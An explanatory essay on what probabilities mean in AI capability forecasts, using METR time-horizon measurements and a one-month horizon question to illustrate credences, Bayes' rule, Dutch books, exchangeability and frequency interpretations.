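# What probabilities mean in AI forecasts when the causes of progress are not understood

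## What an AI forecast says, and which causes are unknown

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date, or about what will happen once they can do it. Forecasters usually attach a probability to the claim. Some ask experts for estimates, some use prediction markets (where people stake money or points on outcomes), and others extend past trends in computing power or test scores. Their results differ considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, markets and computing-power models placed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the 2030s. The median estimate in the latest large expert survey was 2047, for a stricter milestone, machines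 that outperform humans at every task. The think tank RAND published the review, most of which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, who also checked the text.

An engineer can calculate from the strength of steel and the force of wind that a bridge will probably survive a storm, but nobody can calculate the abilities of next year's AI system in that way. So readers can fairly ask what the probability in an AI forecast refers to and where the forecaster got it.

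### Events, dates and levels

The simplest kind of forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A range like this may reflect disagreement among several forecasters, or a shared estimate that they could not narrow further.

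A forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster words the event. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts' median forecast in the survey just mentioned was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Mowshowitz lists several other things people mean by "timelines", including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

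A forecaster can spread probability over all possible dates for an event, and usually quotes the median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier put a 50% probability on its arrival before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the authors now think 2027 is the likely year, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

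*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note, gives the reason for using the median instead of the mean, the more familiar average. The event may never happen, because a war might stop development or governments might ban it for good. "Never" has no date to average, so the mean is undefined, or infinite if "never" is treated as a date infinitely far off. This holds even if the probability of "never" is only 1%.

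A made-up example shows how much the summaries can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to 2028, 20% to 2032, 20% to 2060 and 20% to never. The mode, or single most probable date, is 2028. The median is 2032, because the running total first passes 50% there. The conditional mean, which leaves out the "never" cases and averages the rest, is 2037. Two people who give their timelines as 2028 and 2032 may therefore hold the same opinion.

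The last form of forecast is about the level a measured quantity will reach by a given date. The most important quantity here is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which evaluators estimate that an AI system succeeds half the time. It measures how hard a task the system can manage, regardless of how long the system itself runs.

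In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she set her median at 24 hours, giving a 60% probability to the range between about 15 and 40 hours and 20% to anything above it. Within weeks METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

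### One working month by the end of 2027

One test case is whether a publicly measured AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027. A working month here is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A forecast of dates gives the probability that this happens before 2028. A forecast of levels gives the probability that the longest horizon measured by the end of 2027 is at least 167 hours. The two probabilities must be equal, because the longest horizon measured so far can never decrease.

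The word "publicly" matters because an unreleased model could pass 167 hours inside a company and leave the public question open. METR investigated Anthropic's internal work in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind that acceleration were unreleased models that outsiders know only by codenames. Some released models may also be missing from METR's list, which METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is not a complete record of the most capable models.

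In May 2026 METR added a warning to the same page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using, so a reading of 167 hours from those tasks would have meant very little. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measure therefore changed while forecasters were making predictions about it.

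A "yes" would also mean less than it seems to, because a system with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to do a month of somebody's actual job. METR's time horizons come mostly from self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times higher.

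### What developers cannot read and what companies do not publish

Developers choose a model's network structure, training data and objective, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (up to trillions of numbers) until the outputs score well. The trained network may be able to debug a program, although nobody wrote down the steps for doing so. The steps it uses are encoded in the parameter values, where developers mostly cannot read them.

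The causes of AI progress are poorly understood even though nothing is physically hidden. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so exact analysis is possible in principle. In practice the networks are too large and the data too messy, so researchers rely on regularities that recur in experiments, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. Nguyen argues that these regularities typically apply only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. They may therefore not hold for the systems forecasters want to know about, which are larger than any yet built.

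*Opaque causes* are causes that exist but that a forecaster cannot describe well enough to derive the outcome from them. The computation a neural network learns is opaque to everyone, including its developers. Companies often don't disclose their computing power, data and training methods, so these causes are also opaque to outsiders.

METR investigated Anthropic, where its researchers had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)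 reports the company's explanation that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) notes that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Companies could end the secrecy by choice, or a law could make them. OpenAI has disclosed some information. Its *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours was 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October, and argued that AI developers should have to report such indicators. But disclosure would not make the networks understandable. METR's staff saw the unredacted data, and they and Anthropic's researchers still had doubts about how to interpret it. Infobae adds that METR's understanding of what might hold progress back changed several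 times during the eleven weeks.

Forecasters do not know how the inputs to AI progress produce its outputs, so they look at inputs such as the date, investment and computing power, and at outputs such as test scores and time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, which rests on a fitted trend, from 5.5 months to 4 after new measurements. Partly for that reason, his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also made a judgement that such an AI would need a time horizon of one year (at 80% reliability) rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

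The weak step is inferring the event from the output. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to their milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now also use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Perhaps unsurprisingly, people with similar training in the same organisation can look at the same data and disagree widely, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

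### The arithmetic that every forecast has to obey

However a forecaster arrives at the numbers, a few rules govern how they fit together. All the figures below are invented.

Under the addition rule, the probability that either of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities if they cannot both happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to a system first reaching the one-month horizon before 2027, 15% to the first half of 2027 and 25% to the second half. The probability of "yes" is then 45%, and the remaining 55% covers every later date and "never". If the two events *can* both happen, one must subtract the probability that both do from the sum. Suppose company A has a 30% probability of reaching the horizon in time, company B has 25%, and the probability that both do is 15%. The probability that at least one does is 30 + 25 − 15 = 40%.

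A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Forecasts often contain a condition that readers leave out when they repeat the forecast. The AI Futures Project's claim about 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives our question a probability of 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Their unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. They can honestly give 60% as their forecast if there is no slowdown and 45% as their overall forecast.

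Bayes' rule is for changing a probability when evidence comes in. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before this evidence. Suppose it is 45% for the one-month horizon, and METR then publishes a reading of 80 hours in the summer of 2027. The forecaster thinks such a reading is 80% likely if the answer will be "yes" and 40% likely if it will be "no". Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, 45 are "yes", and 36 of those include the reading. The other 55 are "no", and 22 of those include it. The reading therefore occurs in 58 possibilities, of which 36 are "yes", so the new probability is 36/58, or about 62%.

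The 80 and the 40 affected the update only through their ratio. Had the forecaster thought the reading equally likely either way, the probability would have stayed at 45%. thezvi makes essentially this complaint about the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic, asking what people expected it to contain when the company had already been saying that its development was fast. Someone who fully expected the report's contents should hardly have changed their forecast.

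The forecaster has to get the 80% and the 40% from past trends or from judgement, because the causes are opaque for an AI system. With a roulette wheel, one could calculate the corresponding figures from the wheel's layout. Bayes' rule can't be used to check whether the forecaster's figures are any good.

### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can reflect randomness in the world or a gap in somebody's knowledge. Before a croupier spins a roulette wheel, the players are unsure of the result because it varies from spin to spin. Statisticians call this *aleatory* uncertainty. If the ball has landed but a cloth covers the wheel, the result is settled and the players do not know it. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and lifting the cloth removes it.

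The 50% in a time horizon is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR runs each system six times on every task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, solved roughly a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If you do not know which of these tasks comes next, something near 50% is a sensible forecast. Knowing the task removes most of the uncertainty for about two thirds of them. For the other third, the outcome is still uncertain when you know the task, and that uncertainty looks much more like the wheel's.

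The measurements also involve a lot of ignorance. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model's ability was hard to measure, not because it varied that much. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made an upper limit difficult to find. Testing it on harder tasks would narrow the interval without changing the model.

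Most of the doubt about the one-month question seems to be of this epistemic kind. Present training methods either can or cannot produce such a system in time, and nobody knows which. Some of the doubt is about decisions people have yet to make, such as whether to slow down, and it is less obvious whether that doubt is epistemic.

If a forecaster answers the question with "60%", we can ask what the number means and, separately, what would justify it. "I am fairly confident" has a clear enough meaning even if the speaker has no good reason for the confidence. Conversely, a forecaster may have carefully counted how often past trends continued, and it may still be unclear what that count has to do with this particular trend.

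Philosophers and statisticians have given three main accounts of what such a number is. On the first, 60% is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the second, it is a fact about the world, either the frequency of "yes" in a set of similar cases (a *reference class*) or a *chance*, a physical tendency of the set-up itself. On the third, it is derived from ignorance. If the evidence gives no reason to favor any possibility over the others, each gets equal probability, and 60% is the share of them that are a "yes".

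## Probability as degree of belief

If 60% is a degree of belief, there has to be some way to tell it from a belief of 50%. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, proposed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" to measure belief by what people would do, and especially by which bets they would accept. He did not think the number could measure the strength of a feeling, because people feel very little about the things they take for granted, which are the things they believe most firmly.

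### How to put a number on a belief

A ticket pays $100 if the answer to the one-month question is "yes" and nothing if it is "no". A forecaster who would buy the ticket at any price below $60 and sell it at any price above $60 has a credence of 0.6 in "yes".

Money complicates this, because a forecaster who can't afford to lose $60 may turn down a ticket that they think is worth more. Ramsey therefore measured the prizes by how much the person values them, which economists call *utility*. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether they get a result with utility a for certain, or a gamble with utility b if the answer is "yes" and c if it is "no". The gamble's average value is pb + (1 − p)c, where p is the person's credence in "yes". Setting this equal to a gives

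p = (a − c) / (b − c).

If b is 100, c is 0 and a is 60, the credence is 0.6.

In that essay Ramsey was still describing how people's minds work. He dropped this psychological approach in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, and treated degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

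The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at almost the same theory at about the same time, without knowing of Ramsey's work. De Finetti (1937) gave the full account in *La prévision*, which appeared in English as "Foresight". It treats probabilities as the prices at which a person would take either side of a bet.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started from even less, assuming only that a person can choose between options and that the choices meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. And if two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, that result must not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility.

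Forecasters can use comparisons like Savage's to find their own credence. Suppose a forecaster can choose between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the answer to the forecast question is "yes", and the second wins if a roulette ball lands in one of a chosen set of slots on a wheel with 100 equal slots. If they would choose the first bet over 55 slots but the second when it covers 65, their credence in "yes" is between 0.55 and 0.65, and more comparisons will narrow the range. Because the prize is the same either way, it doesn't matter how much they value money.

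### Bets that lose whatever happens

So far, someone could have a credence of 0.6 in "yes" and 0.5 in "no". Ramsey and de Finetti both argued that this would be a mistake, because a bookmaker could sell that person a *Dutch book*, which is a set of bets that the person considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Here the bookmaker sells one ticket on each answer, and each ticket pays $100 if it wins.

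| | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "yes", bought for $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Ticket on "no", bought for $50 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 would sell both tickets for a total of $90 and then have to pay out $100. Only credences that add up to exactly 1 prevent a guaranteed loss.

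De Finetti called credences *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and showed that these are exactly the credences that obey the rules of probability. One half of the proof shows that credences that obey the rules are coherent. If a person's prices follow the rules, every bet at those prices, and every combination of such bets, has an expected gain of zero by the person's own probabilities. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so there can't be one.

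Forecasters often meet the same question in two different wordings and may give inconsistent answers. Someone might give 60% to a system reaching the one-month (167-hour) horizon before 2028, and a week later give 50% to the longest horizon measured by the end of 2027 being under 167 hours. Exactly one of these must turn out true, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Hardly anyone would give both answers if they had to answer both questions in the same minute.

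The expert survey may contain a similar incoherence. Its median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to do every job. Machines that achieved the first could presumably do the second, so one would expect the dates to be close. However, a gap between two medians can't prove that any one respondent was incoherent, and some may have thought the later date was about when employers would actually replace everyone.

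Incoherent probabilities can lose a forecaster money, but Ramsey also objected that an incoherent person values the same thing differently depending on how somebody describes it. That objection still applies to forecasters who avoid the loss, either by refusing to bet or by buying the first ticket, seeing what the bookmaker is doing and turning down the second. A forecaster who turns down the second ticket for this reason has noticed that 0.6 and 0.5 are inconsistent, and should change one of them.

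### What coherence and Bayes' rule leave open

Coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives 95% to "yes" and 5% to "no" is coherent, and so is one who gives 2% to "yes" and 98% to "no". Both are coherent whether they studied METR's data for a month or guessed.

Bayes' rule adds a requirement about how credences change. The philosopher David Lewis found a Dutch book against people who plan to break it. The forecaster in the previous section gave 58% to METR publishing a reading of 80 hours in the summer of 2027, and 62% to "yes" if that happened. Suppose they plan to give "yes" only 50% when they see the reading. A bookmaker sells them two tickets at prices that are fair by their own credences. The first costs $62 and pays $100 if the answer is "yes", with a full refund if the reading never appears. The second costs $5.80 and pays $10 if the reading appears.

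If there is no reading, the forecaster gets the $62 back but loses $5.80. If there is a reading, they make $4.20 on the small ticket. But they now think the large ticket is worth $50, so they sell it back at that price and lose $12, which leaves them with an overall loss of $7.80.

This is an argument for having the plan and sticking to it. It doesn't give anyone the right prior or likelihoods, so forecasters who all follow Bayes' rule can still reach different probabilities from the same reading. Someone who began at 5% instead of 45%, and agreed that the reading was twice as likely given "yes", would move only to about 10%. A third forecaster might think that a system on its way to 167 hours by December would probably be well past 80 by the summer. If they began at 45% and thought the reading 30% likely given "yes" and 40% likely given "no", the reading would lower their probability to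 38%.

Real changes of mind also don't fit the rule neatly. Kokotajlo revised his forecast partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and it is hard to say what probability he had previously given to being that impressed.

### Why opaque causes don't prevent a credence

The *mind projection fallacy*, named by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is the error of mistaking one's own state of knowledge for a property of the thing one is thinking about. An AI forecaster would commit it by treating the 60% as a property of the network. If a developer finishes training a network tomorrow, its 50% time horizon on a fixed set of tasks either is or isn't above 167 hours. The 60% describes the forecaster's information and doesn't correspond to any of the network's parameters.

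De Finetti put this more provocatively, with the slogan "Probability does not exist". He objected to treating probability as anything more than a degree of belief. In his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces with notes, he complains that attempts to give the theory a nobler or more scientific status have only caused confusion.

On this view, two people can give different probabilities for the same machine without either being mistaken. An Anthropic employee who has watched an unreleased model at work might give 90%, while an outsider gives 60%. Neither needs to know how training produced the model's abilities to give a probability. Their ignorance of the causes is one reason their credences stay away from 0 and 1, and those credences would change if researchers learned to interpret the networks.

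A probability that expresses a degree of belief may have very little to do with the world. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay about estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity, argues that a claim that can't be wrong about the world contains no information about it. Its question for somebody who says 30% is what outcome would show that they were mistaken.

A single outcome gives weak evidence about which of two forecasters is better, and a long series of questions gives more. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to the one-month horizon and another gives 30%. A "yes" favours the first forecaster by three to one, because they gave it three times the probability, and a "no" favours the second by seven to one, because they gave it 70% rather than 10%. The Cosmos Institute accepts something close to this for AI capabilities. It praises researchers who bet early that more computing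 power would keep improving performance, because events could have proved them wrong.

### Exchangeability

The subjective account also has to explain why anybody should pay attention to past results, since a coherent forecaster could ignore them. De Finetti's explanation begins with the judgement that the order of results doesn't matter. Suppose METR gives a system a series of similar tasks and writes 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The series is *exchangeable* for a forecaster if their probability for any run of results depends only on how many successes it contains. With three tasks, the forecaster must find 1, 1, 0 as likely as 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1.

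De Finetti's representation theorem is about what follows from this judgement. If a forecaster considers an endless series of such results exchangeable, their probabilities must have the form

P(x1, …, xn) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ).

Here x1 to xn are the first n results, s is the number of successes among them, and μ is a probability distribution over θ, which runs from 0 to 1. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The forecaster reasons as if the results came from tossing a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing on "success", and μ is the forecaster's opinion about θ.

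As an example, suppose a forecaster puts half of μ on θ = 0.8 and half on θ = 0.3. The probability of success on the first task is then 0.55. The probability of the run 1, 1, 0 is

½ × 0.8² × 0.2 + ½ × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.064 + 0.0315 = 0.0955.

After seeing that run, the forecaster raises their weight on 0.8 from 50% to 0.064/0.0955, or 67%, and their probability of success on the fourth task to about 64%. If the system succeeds on 80% of several hundred tasks, nearly all the weight will be on 0.8. The forecaster can learn from the observed frequency in this way without believing that θ is a physical chance in the system.

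Galavotti argues in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti* that statisticians could take the subjective account seriously only once de Finetti had used exchangeability to connect degree of belief with frequency.

The theorem applies only if the forecaster thinks order is irrelevant, and the order of successive AI releases clearly matters. A forecaster who judged releases exchangeable would have to think Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was as likely to come before GPT-5's two-hour horizon as after it.

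Treating releases as an exchangeable series would be absurd for the one-month question. As long as the question is open, every release that METR has measured counts as a 0, because none has reached 167 hours. In an exchangeable series, another 0 can never raise the probability that the next result will be a 1, and usually lowers it. So a forecaster would usually become more doubtful with each new release, even if each had twice the time horizon of the last.

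Forecasters therefore have to treat something else as exchangeable, and deviations from a trend are a natural choice. They can draw a line on which the time horizon doubles at a steady rate and measure how far above or below it each record-setting system falls. The systems improve over time, but the order of the deviations may not matter. Poirier notes that versions of the theorem exist for many quantities besides successes and failures, so forecasters can apply it to deviations of any size.

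Suppose the line reaches 120 hours at the end of 2027. A "yes" then requires a system about 39% above the line. If 6 of the last 20 record-setting systems were at least that far above it, a forecaster who judges the deviations exchangeable, and had no strong opinion about them beforehand, should end up with a probability of around 30%. (These figures are invented.)

The deviations may not be exchangeable, for several reasons. If progress has sped up, as METR found inside Anthropic, most recent systems will be above the old line, and the next one probably will be too. METR has also changed its set of tasks, so a deviation from before a change may not mean the same thing as one from after it. Models from one company share methods and data, so they may all deviate from the line in the same direction. De Finetti described a weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, for series that are exchangeable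 only within groups. A forecaster could group the systems by company, but each group would then contain only a few.

The theorem doesn't help anyone choose between these options. A person who understood the causes of progress could tell whether an acceleration was likely to last, and so whether the next deviation would resemble the earlier ones. Without that understanding, people can still have a credence, but it is much harder for them to defend the judgement that the future will be like the past.

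### Whether evidence brings forecasters together

Subjectivists often respond to worries about arbitrary priors by pointing out that priors tend to matter less as evidence accumulates. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. If two people update by Bayes' rule on the same growing body of evidence, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, then each must be certain that their opinions will *merge*. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero as the evidence grows.

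The theorem is about what happens in the long run, and there is no general limit on how long that takes. A study from spring 2023 suggests it could be a very long time. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something comparably irreversible) by 2100. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

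Both estimates are coherent if the worried group gives an 80% probability to no such catastrophe happening and the sceptics give 99.88%. The effect of evidence is easier to see in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the worried group's odds are 208 times as high. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates on evidence by multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

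Suppose both groups see evidence that they consider 208 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. The sceptics would move to 20%, where the worried group started, and the worried group would move to 98%. As long as the groups agree about the likelihood ratios, the worried group's odds will remain 208 times the sceptics' odds. Their probabilities come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near 0 or both near 1.

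People who disagree this much will probably disagree about the likelihood ratios too. The participants had plenty of exposure to new information and each other's arguments, but most of the gap remained. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal article about the exercise, is partly about the limits of this kind of collaboration.

The theorem is slightly more useful for the one-month question, because METR keeps publishing new measurements. But there may be only a few record-setting systems before the end of 2027, so two forecasters who start at 20% and 60% could still be far apart in the last few months and agree only once the outcome is known, when a forecast is no longer useful.

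### Are subjective estimates just guesses?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) directly criticise the use of credences in AI forecasting. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a subjective estimate.

An insurer uses induction when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing different past cases might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases. On one view, the extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

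Scientists can use theory to estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. There is no such model for AI. Some people estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than anything in the asteroid case. It also doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

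That leaves subjective estimates, which they call guesses. They argue that a subjective estimate still needs induction or deduction behind it, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining that reasoning. Their main evidence is a large forecasting tournament from 2022. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Hardly any of the participants' written explanations used a quantitative model.

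Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and about governments that might restrict people's freedom because of that risk. They say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, are more achievable, partly because forecasters can build up a track record. So their argument gives no reason to dismiss a 60% forecast for the one-month horizon.

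In a reply, Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers use phrases like "very unlikely", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

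She also argues that probabilities are useful even without a clear set of past cases, and gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. It had risen to 45% by 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles confidently predicting opposite outcomes. Russia invaded on 24 February.

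This example supports her argument less than it seems to. The Metaculus question was resolved within weeks, new evidence arrived almost every day, and Russia had attacked its neighbours before. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works reasonably well for geopolitical events. That doesn't tell us much about forecasts of human extinction, which has no earlier cases and would leave no one alive to record the outcome.

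Another of Hickman's examples makes her case better, though unintentionally, because it contains a mistake that nobody could have found if she had used words instead of numbers. She describes someone who gives extinction by AI a probability of one in a million. This person gives a 1% probability to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These three credences are inconsistent. One percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total probability of extinction. To be consistent with the other two credences, their estimate after the attack could be at most one in 10,000.

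Narayanan and Kapoor present their three methods as more separate than they are. On de Finetti's account, the insurer also relies on a subjective judgement that the drivers are similar enough to treat as exchangeable. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less admit this when they write that there is never a single correct set of past cases, and that the difference between car accidents and extinction is one of degree. The insurer differs in the number of outcomes it can observe. Thousands of accidents will bring insurers with very different priors to nearly the same rate, but nothing has brought the two groups at 20% and 0.12% to a similar agreement. "Guess" therefore seems a fair word for both numbers, and a government would struggle to justify a costly policy by citing either.

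Declining to give a number doesn't remove the need to guess. Someone who says that restrictions would probably increase the risk is still making a judgement about an unprecedented event, with no past cases or theory to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good principle for deciding who has to justify themselves, but it can't be used to estimate how large the risk is.

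The one-month question is somewhere between car accidents and extinction. Forecasters have no theory from which to deduce the answer, but they do have several years of measured time horizons. Two forecasters who treat deviations from the same line as exchangeable should nearly agree after twenty readings, even if their priors were quite different. If one fits the line to every reading since 2019 and the other uses only the recent readings, which show faster growth, their forecasts may differ widely even though both forecasters are coherent.

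## Probability as frequency or physical chance

A forecaster defending 60% against someone with a different prior would like support that doesn't depend on either person's beliefs, and the obvious choice is a count. In 1876 the English logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys among newborn children, concluded that a probability is nothing more than such a proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this view *finite frequentism*. On this view, the probability of an attribute in a class of actual cases is the share of those cases that have it.

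### Actual and imagined frequencies

Anyone can check a probability defined as a frequency. If METR runs a model 200 times on a task and the model succeeds 140 times, the probability of success among those runs is 70%, whatever METR or the developer believes.

The definition ties probability too closely to the count. Under it, a fair coin that landed heads nine times out of ten would have a 90% probability of heads. A coin tossed a million and one times could not have a probability of heads of exactly one half, because the number of tosses is odd. A coin that was never tossed would have no probability of heads, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

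If someone tosses a coin only once, the frequency of heads is either 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this the *problem of the single case*, and it affects most AI forecasts. The one-month question will get only one answer, by the end of 2027 at the latest. Until then there are no outcomes to count, and afterwards the frequency of "yes" will be 0% or 100%. On Venn's view, a forecast of 60% can only be about a larger class of questions that includes this one.

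Later frequentists, such as Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, replaced the actual cases with imagined ones. They identified probability with the value that a frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. Von Mises called an endless series a *collective* if the frequency of each result approaches a limit and no betting system changes that limit. A betting system here is any rule that selects trials using only the results before them, such as "bet on every toss that follows a head". In the series heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, the frequency of heads approaches one half, but the series isn't a collective because every toss that follows a head is a tail.

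Von Mises accepted that this leaves single cases without probabilities. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know the person's health in detail. He would presumably have said the same about a 60% probability that AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2027.

Imagined frequencies have problems of their own. No real series is endless, and a finite series doesn't restrict the limit that the frequency would approach if the series continued forever. A thousand heads in a row could be the start of a series in which the frequency of heads approaches 10%. The limit also depends on the order of the trials. The frequency of even numbers approaches a half when the whole numbers are listed in their usual order, but a quarter when they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth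 place. It is also hard to say what would happen if people tossed a coin forever, since a real coin would wear out.

Reichenbach was more willing than von Mises to speak of the probability of a single event. He treated it as a convenient fiction, a way of talking about the frequency in a class that contains the event, so the probability depends on which class is chosen.

### Which cases to count

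The *reference class problem* is that every event belongs to many classes, which can give it different probabilities. A man who wants to know his probability of living to 80 can look at how often men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname live that long, and he will probably find a different frequency for each group.

The one-month question has it too. For a "yes", the record has to grow about fourteenfold from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. It has just under 23 months to do so, which means doubling about every six months. One forecaster takes all the 23-month stretches in METR's series, starting a new stretch each month, and finds that the record grew at least fourteenfold in 60% of them. Another collects past predictions that some AI milestone was less than two years away, and finds that 25% came true. (Both percentages are invented.)

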